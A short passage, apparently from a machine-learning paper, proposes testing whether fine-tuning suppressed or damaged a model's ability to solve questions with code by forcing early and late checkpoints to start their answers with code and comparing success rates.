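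A more direct test would use the models trained on words and code, where fixing the opening of an answer can force its format. For each question that a late checkpoint almost always answers in words, the test would force both that checkpoint and an early one to start with code, then compare their success rates. Equal rates would mean that fine-tuning had only suppressed the code route, while a much lower rate at the late checkpoint would mean that fine-tuning had damaged the model's ability to solve the question with code.
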